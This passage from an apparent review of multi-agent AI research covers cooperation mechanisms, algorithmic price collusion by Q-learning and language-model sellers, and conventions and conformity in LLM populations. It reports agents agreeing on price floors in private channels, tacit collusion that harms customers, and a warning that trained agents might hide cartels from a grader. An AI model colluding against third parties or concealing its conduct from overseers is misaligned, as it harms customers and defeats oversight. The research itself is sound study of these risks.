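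In a population of half cooperators and half defectors, paired at random to play a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, cooperators average 1.5 and defectors 3. The cooperators' share therefore falls from 50% to about 46% after one step, and it keeps falling. If a contract makes a lone defector pay its partner 3, the averages swap and the cooperators' share rises to about 54% instead.

Over 1,000 simulated steps without a mechanism, selection drove out GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, and the average payoff fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With mechanisms, the average rose to 0.992 under repetition, 1.000 under mediation and 0.999 under contracting. The simulation could not cover reputation, because each agent's payoff depended on a changing series of partners. The models themselves did not change, so the gains came from models that used the mechanisms well displacing those that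 did not.

This is encouraging, but starting with equal shares of each model probably helped repetition. In a population of only permanent retaliators and permanent defectors, with the usual payoffs and an 80% chance of another round, retaliators earn more only if they make up over a seventh of the population. Below that share, selection favours defection. Mediation has no such threshold in the simple game. An agent that delegates to the mediator gets 1 against a direct defector, the same as another defector would, and 3 against another agent that delegates, so even a few delegating agents can spread. The simulation also only selected among six existing models, whereas real competition might well train models to exploit the mechanisms.

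### Equilibria that agents have to find

By the theorem, all four mechanisms have a cooperative equilibrium, yet their average payoffs ranged from 0.227 to 0.801. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", or how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and use that to decide well. A contract states the new payoffs. With mediation, the agent's final choice is only whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to interpret a history, work out what it predicts and decide how to respond.

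Some of the models' behaviour fits this explanation. Under the reputation mechanism, 58% of their reasoning expressed uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies, far more than under the other mechanisms. Models did worse with the extended record, even though it contained the information that the standing rule needs. They also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record, which gives an agent little reason to build a good record. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler form of reputation, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%. Universal defection gives 1 and universal cooperation gives 2. Theory predicts that the payoff should rise, because a good reputation is more valuable when more rounds are likely to follow.

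The evidence does not establish that legibility is the cause. The agents had no way to agree on how to read a record, so a model could understand the rules perfectly and still not know whether others would treat a past defection as unjustified or as fair punishment. A better test would have the platform apply the standing rule itself and show each agent only whether its partner was in good standing. If cooperation then rose to the level seen with contracts, the earlier failure would have been due to how the records were presented, not to reputation itself.

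Tewolde similarly cautions that the study tested particular implementations, not whole families of mechanisms. The voting stage may explain much of the success of mediation and contracting, because the group often needed only one well-designed proposal, and agents that could not draft a good contract could still recognise one. In most games, at least one proposal won every participant's approval between 70% and 90% of the time. GPT-4o and Qwen3 were less reliable with mediators and often failed to delegate to the winning one. The experimenters only partly designed the cooperation under these two mechanisms, since they built the procedure and the models wrote the terms.

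### Cooperating with a similar agent

Another mechanism is to tell agents how similar they are. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) extends the disputed argument for cooperating with a near copy to partners that are only partly similar. In its model, an agent believes that if it changes its choice, its partner will make the same change with probability *b* and otherwise keep its original choice. With the usual payoffs, an agent that defects from mutual cooperation expects 1 with probability *b* and 5 otherwise, or 5 − 4*b* on average. Continued cooperation gives it 3, so it does best to keep cooperating if *b* is at least 1/2. An agent that counts only what its choice causes would reject this calculation and defect at any level of similarity.

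Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a single prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, but never cooperated at 100%. GPT-4o chose largely at random.

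The source of the score made surprisingly little difference. In a second test, with five of the models, the prompt attributed the score to one of ten sources. Some were relevant to the game, such as moral dilemmas or problems in decision theory, and two were random: coin tosses and die rolls. Gemini and Claude responded to the random scores much as they did to the meaningful ones. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly discounted the random scores, but still cooperated in roughly 25% and 67% of cases, respectively, when a random score was 100%. GPT defected regardless of the source.

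The same study also measured the models' actual similarity and had them play with those scores. Scores based on how often two models gave the same answers to moral dilemmas recovered about 73% of the possible gain, and scores based on a personality test recovered about 71%. Scores based on a hard exam recovered only 2%, because the models' answers differed so much. When models judged their own similarity from each other's reasoning, they rated themselves highly similar even on that exam, and cooperated more.

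Kundu and colleagues rank the moral and personality scores second among the tested mechanisms, just above mediation. But they compare a result from the prisoner's dilemma alone with CoopEval's averages over four dilemmas. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, repetition recovered 77% of the possible gain, mediation 83% and contracting 84%, so the similarity scores would rank below all three there. The two studies also tested somewhat different models. More seriously, anyone who can invent a similarity score may be able to persuade some models to cooperate with an agent that will exploit them. Kundu and colleagues warn against using signals that agents cannot verify.

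### Enforcement and identity

In CoopEval, software recorded every action correctly and applied every payment. Between real agents, a platform, an operator or a court would have to do this, and would sometimes miss a defection. If the enforcer catches a lone defector with probability *p*, the expected payment is *pt*, which must be above 2. If it catches half of all defections, *t* must be above 4, which is nearly everything the defector gained. The agent or its operator must also be able to pay. To ensure this, a platform could require a deposit when the agents sign, which would work even if they never met again. Tewolde and colleagues add that agents often cannot transfer what they value, because an object may be worth far more to its owner than to whoever receives it.

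Mediation requires less observation. The mediator needs to know only which agents have delegated to it, and it can take the cooperative action itself instead of checking afterwards whether the agents took it. But the agents have to give it authority, perhaps over their accounts or computing resources, and trust it to follow its announced plan. A compromised mediator could misuse every agent that had delegated to it.

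Reputation depends most on lasting identity. If an agent can change its name for free and others treat newcomers as innocent, it can defect in every round and get 5 each time, while an honest agent gets 3. A registration fee above 2 would remove the gain, but honest newcomers would pay it too. The models cooperate more with strangers than with recent cooperators, which would make a new name even more attractive.

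If agents are to cooperate by reading each other's programs, each needs proof that the code it reads is the code that will act. Language models add a further difficulty, because nobody can reliably predict a model's choice by reading its billions of parameters. Agents could still identify exact copies by comparing files, but Kundu and colleagues point out that the copies would need to have the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompts. Agents that work for different users would rarely have all of these in common.

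### Mechanisms that help cartels

All of these mechanisms can also stabilise collusion. The theorem's premise compares only the players' own payoffs, so it applies to two shops that prefer high prices as well as to two agents that share disk space. A contract that makes the first shop to cut its price pay the other could keep prices high even if the shops competed only once.

Some arrangements of this kind look like favours to customers but can make them pay more. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that if sellers promise to match their competitors' prices, charging the monopoly price can become a dominant strategy for all of them. In the shops' prisoner's dilemma, a shop gets 5 by cutting its price only if its rival keeps charging more. If the rival has promised to match any cut, both shops get 1, so neither gains by cutting first. "Efficiency" here means efficiency for the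 sellers, not their customers.

In their impact statement, Tewolde and colleagues warn of collusion, and Tewolde lists it as an open question whether mechanisms can support beneficial cooperation without also helping agents harm third parties. Contracts and mediators have written terms, which a platform can read before agreeing to enforce them. It could reject an agreement to keep prices above a certain level, though it might not recognise the same agreement in a less obvious form. Collusion through repeated interaction is much harder for a platform to prevent, because sellers that meet in the same market every day can punish price cuts without its help.

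## Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

Many sellers already let software set their prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, where over a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. If such programs learn by themselves to keep prices high, the result is tacit collusion, collusion sustained without any agreement or direct communication.

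### Two shops

Economists usually study this with the Bertrand game, in which competing firms set prices at the same time and customers then decide where to buy. If the products are identical, the cheaper firm gets every customer, so the firms undercut each other until the price falls to cost. Calvano and colleagues use a version with slightly different products, in which the more expensive firm keeps some of its customers.

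Suppose two shops each pay $1 per unit, and 100 customers choose between the first shop, the second shop and buying nothing. Let *x* = e^(4(2 − *p*)) measure how attractive a shop is at price *p*. The first shop then sells

*q*₁ = 100*x*₁ / (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1)

units and makes a profit of *q*₁(*p*₁ − 1). The 1 in the denominator stands for buying nothing. If both shops charge $1.47, neither can gain by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. A single owner of both shops would charge $1.92. The table shows the profits at these two prices, with the row shop's first.

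| | Rival charges $1.92 | Rival charges $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge $1.92** | 34, 34 | 12, 37 |
| **Charge $1.47** | 37, 12 | 22, 22 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A shop does even better by cutting its price only to $1.66, earning 41 while its rival earns 20. If the rival would respond by charging $1.47 forever, the cut does not pay when the discount factor is at least (41.0 − 33.7)/(41.0 − 22.3), or about 0.39.

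Customers lose more than the shops gain. When both prices rise from $1.47 to $1.92, 21 of the 100 customers stop buying and the rest pay 31% more. By the standard measure of consumer benefit in this model, customers lose about $39 in total, while the two shops together gain $23.

### How the programs learned

Calvano and colleagues gave each shop a program that used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with one entry for each combination of state and action. Here the state is the pair of prices that the shops charged in the previous period, and the action is the program's next price. With 15 possible prices there are 225 states and 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the discounted profit from charging that price in that state and choosing well from then on. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

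*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α)*Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[π + δ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

The old state and price are *s* and *a*, π is the profit just earned, and *s*′ is the new state. The maximum is over all prices *a*′ the program could charge next. The learning rate α, which was 0.15 in the main experiment, determines how far one new result shifts the estimate. The discount factor δ was 0.95.

Suppose both shops have been charging $1.92 and the program's entries for that state are all about 675, the value of earning 33.75 for ever. The program tries $1.66 and makes 41. If the rival does not react, the next state is still worth 675, and the entry for $1.66 rises to about 676. If the rival retaliates, so that the next state is worth only 650, the entry falls to 0.85 × 675 + 0.15 × (41 + 0.95 × 650), or about 672.5. The program can therefore learn that price cuts reduce its long-run profit without any concept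 of retaliation.

The programs had no information about demand, no way to communicate and no instructions to collude. At first they chose every price at random. They did so less often over time, though after 100,000 periods about two thirds of their choices were still random. Each experiment had 1,000 sessions, and a session ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

To measure collusion, Calvano and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the programs had closed:

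Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Across a wide range of learning settings, Δ was between 70% and 90%. In the main experiment it was 85%, equivalent to a profit of about 32 for each shop in the example. Δ fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. In early laboratory experiments, people rarely colluded in markets with three sellers and almost never in larger ones, although some later experiments found more collusion.

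These programs were independent learners, like those that defected almost constantly in Foerster and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiments. The Q-learners may have learned to collude instead because they experimented for far longer and so tried every price many times after every pair of previous prices. But no general theory predicts what independent learners will settle on.

### The forced price cut

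High prices could also mean that the programs had not learned that a price cut would be profitable. To test this, Calvano and colleagues took pairs that had finished learning and forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. Both then went back to their learned strategies. The undercut program lowered its own price in the next period, and the two usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. For example, if both had been charging $1.78, the undercut program dropped to about $1.54. More than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable, and on average they reduced the discounted profit of the program that made them by 3–4%.

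After small cuts, both programs briefly went below the price that the experimenters had imposed. This fits punishment, whereas prices drifting back to their old level would not have dropped further. The programs never learned to retaliate permanently, probably because they were still trying random prices. If both had retaliated permanently, one random cut would have trapped them in low prices, so strategies that let cooperation resume did better.

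Two control experiments support the same interpretation. Programs with no memory of past prices could not retaliate, and their profits were only slightly above the competitive level. When δ was 0.35, a little too low for even permanent retaliation to sustain the monopoly price, Δ fell to 16%, close to the 12% that would result from simply rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available price.

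### Strategy or poor learning?

Poor learning can produce prices that look collusive. A program that stops experimenting too early may keep a low estimate of the profit from a price cut that it tried only a few times, at bad moments. Calvano and colleagues point to an older study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning firms chose how much to produce. The firms restricted output most when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, so the threat of retaliation cannot have been the reason.

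*Artificial Intelligence* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) reports a similar result for programs that traded a storable good, with battery operation as the application. The programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. The paper shows that a regulator could improve the outcome by enforcing decentralised learning or intervening while the programs learn. Abada and Lambin attribute the apparent collusion to imperfect exploration instead of sophisticated strategy. This explanation is less convincing for Calvano's main experiment, because if the programs there had overlooked profitable price cuts, the forced cuts would usually have raised their profits.

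Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that even genuine collusion of this kind is weak evidence about real markets. Q-learning takes far too long to reach it, and both competitors must use the same algorithm, settings and possible prices and start at the same moment. A firm would do better using the first alternative pricing rule they considered, so neither firm has a good reason to stay with Q-learning. They suggest that firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise this closely.

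The objection that learning takes too long is strong. With mid-range settings, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much earlier and that firms could train their programs in simulations before using them. But when they paired trained programs with new partners, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what the programs had learned worked only with their original partners. The new pairs then recovered most of the lost profit in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

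The replies on synchronisation are only partial. Programs still reached a Δ of 71% when one shop's costs were a quarter of the other's, and a little under 60% when a competitor entered and left the market at random. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, also found collusion where a low price might be due to weak demand instead of cheating. The programs started price wars after a low price from either cause, but eventually ended them. So collusion does not require firms to be identical or to observe each other perfectly. Calvano and colleagues leave open whether different kinds of learning program would collude with each other.

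### Language models as price setters

A language model does not need long training in the market, so much of the objection about time does not apply to it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two GPT-4 agents in the same market as the two shops above for 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of both shops' prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans and insights for its next turn. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise long-run profit but did not describe demand, mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also a program.

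Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. The first repeated an instruction not to undermine profitability. The second allowed risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Agents with the first prompt earned close to monopoly profits and sometimes charged more than a monopolist would. With the second prompt, the average price was $1.69 and the average profit was 28.6, about 55% of the way from competitive to monopoly profit. When asked, agents with the first prompt also said that undercutting raises sales, so the second prompt did not give them new information.

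When agents with the two prompts competed, the one with the second prompt charged less and earned more. The other lowered its prices in response, but both still charged more than the competitive price. A seller that knew its rival used the first prompt would therefore prefer the second, which limits how high prices are likely to stay when firms can choose their own prompts.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first prompt. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, about 43% of the way from competitive to monopoly profit. GPT-5.2 colluded less than GPT-4 had with the same prompt, but its prices were still well above the competitive level. A follow-up by Fish and co-authors found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

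The agents' written plans suggest one reason. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset old runs to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and deleted its insights. They then let the agent choose a price again. Prices rose by about 4 cents on average, and fell by about 4 cents when the inserted sentence was about undercutting instead. Deleting the insights cannot explain both results, so the plans themselves had a small effect on prices.

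The evidence that the agents punish price cuts is weaker than for the Q-learners. With the first prompt, an agent's price moved in the same direction as its competitor's previous price, but only by about a tenth as much. A shop that cut its price from $1.92 to $1.66 for one period would gain about 7, then lose less than 3 from a reaction that weak. Unless the agents respond much more strongly to large cuts, they seem to keep prices high more because they expect cuts to start a price war than because they would retaliate themselves. Economists who define collusion by its punishments, as Calvano and colleagues do, might not call this collusion. Fish and colleagues use a broader definition, which covers any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without human design.

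The agents also did not respond to incentives as theory predicts. Fish and colleagues added to the second prompt that profit now is better than profit later. This should have lowered prices, because future punishment matters less to an impatient agent. Instead, the agents wrote about price wars more often and the average price stayed at $1.69, so telling the model to be impatient would not have prevented collusion.

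Agents can also collude by bidding low in auctions or by dividing markets. In auctions where two GPT-4 bidders valued an item equally, they made an average profit of 11.5% of its value, at the seller's expense, when the prompt stressed the benefits of low bids, and under 1% when it stressed winning. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms that sold several goods divided the market by each specialising in certain goods, without communicating directly.

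### Agents that can talk

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents played a Bertrand game. Each paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which niches each seller would cover. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

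When Anthropic then removed all direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but does not report the price level or the number of runs. Sellers with the same costs and nearly identical products might also match prices at close to 10 under fierce competition. The private channel provides clearer evidence of collusion because the agents stated what they were doing.

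According to Anthropic, the sellers stop competing because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. If one agent decides that a price war is pointless, the others probably will too. This would help explain how as many as eight sellers could coordinate. But similarity does not always lead to cooperation. In another Anthropic experiment, the agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all defected at the same time. Testing a mixed group of models from different companies would show how much of the price matching depends on similarity.

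Training can also make a model more willing to join a cartel. According to Anderson, Claude stopped forming illegal cartels in the Vending-Bench Arena simulation once Anthropic left out the training it considered responsible. The cartels were emergent, because Anthropic had presumably meant this training only to make the model good at business and hard to cheat.

This gives developers something to change, but one simulation is not enough to show that the tendency is gone. Anthropic does not say which models played its Bertrand game, so it is unclear whether a model without this training would have refused to fix prices there. Anderson also warns against simply adding a second model to grade the agents' behaviour during training. If cartels still earn a high reward, agents may learn to hide them from the grader.

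### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024). Pricing software became widely available to the stations around 2017, but the researchers had no list of which stations used it. They inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set prices, such as more frequent price changes or faster reactions to rivals. Stations that adopt software may also differ from others in ways that affect profit. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether the station itself would adopt.

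In a 2020 working-paper version of the study, profit margins rose by about 9% on average at stations that adopted the software, but adopters without a local competitor saw no increase. If the software had only estimated demand better, those stations should have benefited too. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted, but rose by about 28% if both did. The rise began about a year after both had adopted, which fits the idea that the programs, or the people who adjusted them, needed time to learn.

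The study cannot show how the software kept margins high, because it infers adoption from prices and does not observe the code. The programs could have learned to retaliate, or their makers could have written rules that discourage price cuts. Either would harm drivers, but only the first would be emergent cooperation. Evidence from other industries is less specific. Fish and colleagues cite a finding that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but this could also happen if AI helped each firm set better prices on its own.

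### The law

Competition law typically targets explicit agreements between competitors. Calvano and colleagues explain that authorities have been fairly lenient towards tacit collusion, partly because they consider it very hard for people to achieve and partly because a suitable remedy is hard to find. If human managers had agreed on the price floors in Anthropic's private channel, they would have formed an ordinary cartel. The agents that followed the public listings board exchanged no promises, so a prosecutor would find it much harder to prove an agreement.

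Recent legal changes in the United States mostly concern software that competitors share. In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement that would restrict how RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords, uses the landlords' private data. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, forbids firms from using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or from coercing others into adopting the algorithm's prices. Two shops that gave the same language model similar instructions might count as sharing an algorithm, but without coercion a court would still have to find an agreement. Neither measure clearly covers programs that learn separately to keep prices high.

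Prosecutors have nevertheless signalled that firms cannot simply blame the software. Daniel Glad, a senior criminal enforcement official at the Justice Department, argued in a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues that a company has no serious antitrust compliance programme if nobody understands how its pricing technology works. He added that "'The model did it' is not compliance". But a merchant who asks the model about this risk may get a misleading answer. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said no, although GPT-4 agents had charged close to monopoly prices in their experiment.

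Den Boer and colleagues think authorities should concentrate for now on software that carries out a cartel agreement or that someone has coded to collude. Calvano and colleagues are more worried, but point out that an authority can obtain a copy of a program and test it in a simulated market, which it cannot do with a manager. A test of a language model would have to include the seller's actual prompt, since a few harmless-looking phrases in the prompt changed prices considerably.

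This kind of collusion is awkward to prevent because it depends on many of the same conditions as useful cooperation. The Q-learners stopped colluding when they had no memory of past prices or gave no weight to future profits. A platform could try hiding prices so that sellers can't react to each other, but customers need to see those prices to find the cheapest shop.

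## Conventions in populations of language models

Unlike sellers that keep prices high, which always have an incentive to undercut each other, agents that only need to make the same choice have no incentive to deviate. They still have to settle on one of several equally good options, possibly without a designer to pick one. The option a population settles on is called a convention.

### Learning from past payoffs

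When Shoham and Tennenholtz studied social laws fixed in advance, they left open whether agents could find such rules by trial and error. They took up this question in *On the emergence of social conventions* (1997). They imagine robots that have worked in a plant for five years when new parts arrive. Assembling the parts requires one of two attachment widgets. Either works, but if two robots use different ones, joining their parts is much harder. The designer programmed the robots before the widgets existed, and so could only have given them a general rule for choosing between options based on experience.

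In their model, two randomly chosen agents meet at a time, and each picks one of two options. Each gains 1 point if they match and loses 1 if they don't. An agent switches when the other option has earned it more in total than its current one over the period it remembers. Suppose an agent has used option A in three meetings and matched its partner only once. A has earned it −1 in total. It has never tried B, so B's total is 0, and the agent switches to B. In this game, the rule amounts to copying whichever option the agent has seen others use more often.

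Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that a population following this rule almost certainly reaches a convention given enough time, and then never leaves it. They also prove that any rule based only on an agent's own experience needs at least on the order of *n* log *n* meetings for *n* agents, because agents that start with the losing option must take part in a meeting before they can change. With 100 agents, it takes about 260 random meetings on average for everyone to have taken part in one. In simulations, the rule came close to the best possible speed if agents forgot old meetings, because the agents they had met might since have changed their choices. Quadrupling the number of options reduced the number of successful runs by less than half.

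The rule also eventually leads to cooperation in their version of the prisoner's dilemma, where each agent loses 2 points if both defect, so both try something else. But this took far too long to be practical, so trial and error is much better at settling on a convention than at escaping a social dilemma.

### The naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether language models form conventions without being given a rule. In each interaction of their naming game, two agents drawn at random from a population of 24 each chose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five interactions. Each agent was instructed to maximise its own points but was not told that it belonged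 to a population, and nothing rewarded agreement across the whole group.

Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed on a name by about the fifteenth round, while the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents reached agreement in a similar number of rounds. When the list of names covered the whole alphabet, populations always settled on A, because individual agents overwhelmingly chose it from the start.

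Some of the ten letters became the convention much more often than others, even though all were equally good. Agents' individual preferences explain only part of this. In a game with two names, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose M in 50.8% of first interactions, which is consistent with no preference. They nearly always kept a name after a success and switched to their partner's after a failure. By the third interaction, they were choosing M about 56% of the time.

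The bias came from how the model responded to its own history. An agent that first played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, had failed twice, and it chose M next 85% of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history should have chosen Q just as often, but it did so only 45% of the time. M therefore became slightly more common, agents that used M succeeded more often, and their success made M more common still. Testing single agents without any history would not have detected this bias.

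### Larger groups, stronger biases

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) examined how this bias depends on the number of agents. They gave four models pairs of socially sensitive words, such as "her" and "his", and measured how likely each model was to choose each word for each of the 1,365 possible memories. They then used these probabilities to simulate populations too large to run directly.

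Interaction could amplify or reverse an individual preference, or create one where there had been none. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", individual agents from the four models started with nearly the same tendencies, but populations of two models converged on "her" and populations of the other two on "his".

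Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" had no initial preference, but groups of 3 settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of 10 72%, and groups of 100 98%. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out as the group grows, so even a slight bias in how agents respond to their histories determines the outcome. A developer who tests ten agents and deploys a thousand could therefore see only a moderate tendency toward a convention that the deployed agents will almost certainly adopt.

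Flint and colleagues call these effects collective misalignment, by which they mean a gap between what individual agents prefer and what the group chooses. They do not claim that either word is better, so the results do not show that groups drift away from human values.

### Overturning a convention

Once a population has settled on a name, no agent gains by changing alone. Ashery and colleagues tested how stable such a convention is by adding a committed minority of agents that always use a different name. In theoretical models, such a minority can convert everyone else once it reaches a threshold of between 10% and 40% of the population. In an experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

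Among language models, the threshold ranged from 2% for Llama 3, where one committed agent in a population of 48 was enough, to 67% for Llama 2. It depended heavily on which name the population held. A small minority could overturn a name that the model's collective bias disfavoured, but overturning a favoured name took many more agents. Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned the disfavoured name without any committed agents.

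These thresholds are not strictly comparable. The Llama 3 agents remembered three interactions instead of five, which probably made them easier to convert, and for the other models a minority counted as large enough only if it succeeded within 30 rounds. Even so, the thresholds vary too widely for a designer to assume the human figure of 25% applies. An attacker who controls one agent might be able to change the convention in some populations but not in others.

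### The majority force

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) removed the reason to match that agents had in the naming game. They started with a group split evenly between two meaningless options. At each step, they showed one random agent all the other agents' current choices and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, got no reward, and were not told to agree or follow the majority.

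Let *m* be the number of agents that support the first option minus the number that support the second, divided by the size of the group. The probability that the selected agent chooses the first option was approximately

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The same curve fitted nine of the ten models, each with its own value of β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. Suppose 30 agents out of 50 support the first option, so that *m* is 0.2. If β is 0, the agent in effect tosses a coin. If β is 1, it joins the majority about 60% of the time, and if β is 3, about 77% of the time.

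Physicists use the same formula in a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom points up or down and tends to line up with the average of all the others. Heat disturbs the atoms at random, and β corresponds to the inverse of temperature. The directions cancel out in a hot magnet, but below a critical temperature most atoms line up and the material becomes magnetic.

For the agents, the critical value is β = 1. As the example shows, an agent with a β of 1 joins a 60% majority about 60% of the time, which leaves the majority roughly unchanged. Majorities shrink back towards an even split if β is lower and grow if it is higher, though not necessarily to 100%. At a β of 1.5, the majority stops growing at about 93% because enough agents still dissent at random.

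Full consensus requires a stronger force (β) in larger groups. When nearly everyone agrees, each agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of *N* has about *N*e^(−2β) dissenters on average. This is below 1 only if β is above ½ ln *N*, the threshold De Marzo and colleagues derive. With a β of 3, a group of 50 has an average of 0.12 dissenters and soon becomes unanimous. A group of 1,000 has about 2.5, so it is unanimous only when nobody happens to dissent. A group of 10,000 has about 25, so this would practically never happen.

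For most models β also fell as the group grew, which lowers the limit on group size. The estimated limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest group tested. A group larger than its limit may still keep a large majority. In one simulation, 150 Llama 3 agents broke up into smaller and smaller groups, but only because the experimenters split any group that was not unanimous.

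### Newer models

All of these models are now old. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) measured how several models, some of them newer, respond to lists of different lengths, and used the results to estimate their limits. He found no limit for Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, which reliably followed even slight majorities however long the list was. He also reports no limit for DeepSeek, whose β stayed at about 1.9, but he uses a threshold of 1, which guarantees only a lasting majority. Under the stricter threshold of ½ ln *N*, a β of 1.9 gives a limit of about 45 agents, though about 97% of agents in larger groups would still agree.

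When Itkin gave GPT-4o the totals for each option along with the list, its limit disappeared. GPT-4o could already tell which option was more common when asked directly, so it seems able to count the list but does not do so reliably when asked only for its own choice. The limit therefore seems to result more from how the prompt presents the information than from a fixed property of the model. Itkin's paper is a single-author preprint that models large groups instead of running them, so its estimates need confirming. But the naming game supports the same conclusion, since its agents never had to read a long list and groups much larger than 80 reached agreement.

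### Agreement is not cooperation

Agents in the naming game cooperate in a minimal sense, since each match benefits both. Agents in the majority force experiment had no goals to advance, so that experiment shows only agreement. De Marzo made this point himself to ScienceAlert, as Öz (2026) reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. He said the results show that "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks. That would require them to divide the work, keep track of what others know and resist the majority when it is wrong.

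Resisting the majority may conflict with quick agreement, because a higher β speeds up consensus and makes dissent rarer. The experiment cannot show how strong this conflict would be in practice, because its agents picked between two meaningless letters and had only others' choices to guide them. Agents might conform much less if they had evidence that the others were wrong.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups whose members do have a preference. Across nine models, they found that conformity could lead individually well-behaved agents into a bad collective state that persisted. The formula above shows how this can happen if we add a constant *h* for the agent's own preference, making it ½[tanh(β*m* + *h*) + 1]. Suppose the first option is safe, the second is unsafe, β is 3 and *h* is 0.5. An agent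 then chooses the safe option 73% of the time when the others are evenly split, but less than 1% of the time when they all choose the unsafe one.

With these numbers, a large group settles on the unsafe option and stays there whenever more than about 63% of its members start with it. Agents that chose independently would rarely start above that share, but a committed minority could push the group past it. A change in circumstances could do the same by making an established practice unsafe.

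How worrying this is depends on what "well behaved" means. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that the study counts an agent as aligned if it follows its own default position, so the agent may not have been perfectly aligned before it met the others. An agent that chooses the safe option 73% of the time is hardly safe even on its own. Still, a developer who saw a moderate problem when testing the agent alone could see a nearly total failure when testing the group.

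### When to announce a convention

When a designer knows the options in advance and can reach every agent, announcing a convention is usually better than waiting for one to emerge. Shoham and Tennenholtz note that a designer who knows agents will have to choose a side of the road can simply have everyone drive on the right from the start. For agents that share files, one line in the prompt could set the date format, so they wouldn't have to learn one through mismatches. Announcing a convention also keeps the choice from depending on luck or a hidden bias, which matters when the options look equally good to the agents but aren't.

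An announced convention may not last if it goes against the model's collective bias. The Llama 3.1 agents that abandoned their convention had only a memory of it. An explicit instruction might have kept them to it, but the experiment did not test this. Where a mismatch would cause serious problems, software could reject any file in the wrong format instead of relying on the agents to remember the convention.

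Letting a convention emerge makes more sense when the options are unknown or keep changing, as with the widgets. It may also be the only choice when agents come from many makers and nobody can instruct them all. Separate announcements can then make matters worse, as with the driving models that had learned American and Indian rules for emergency vehicles. The experiments described here offer little guidance for such mixed groups, because nearly all used copies of a single model.

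## Teams of language models on shared work

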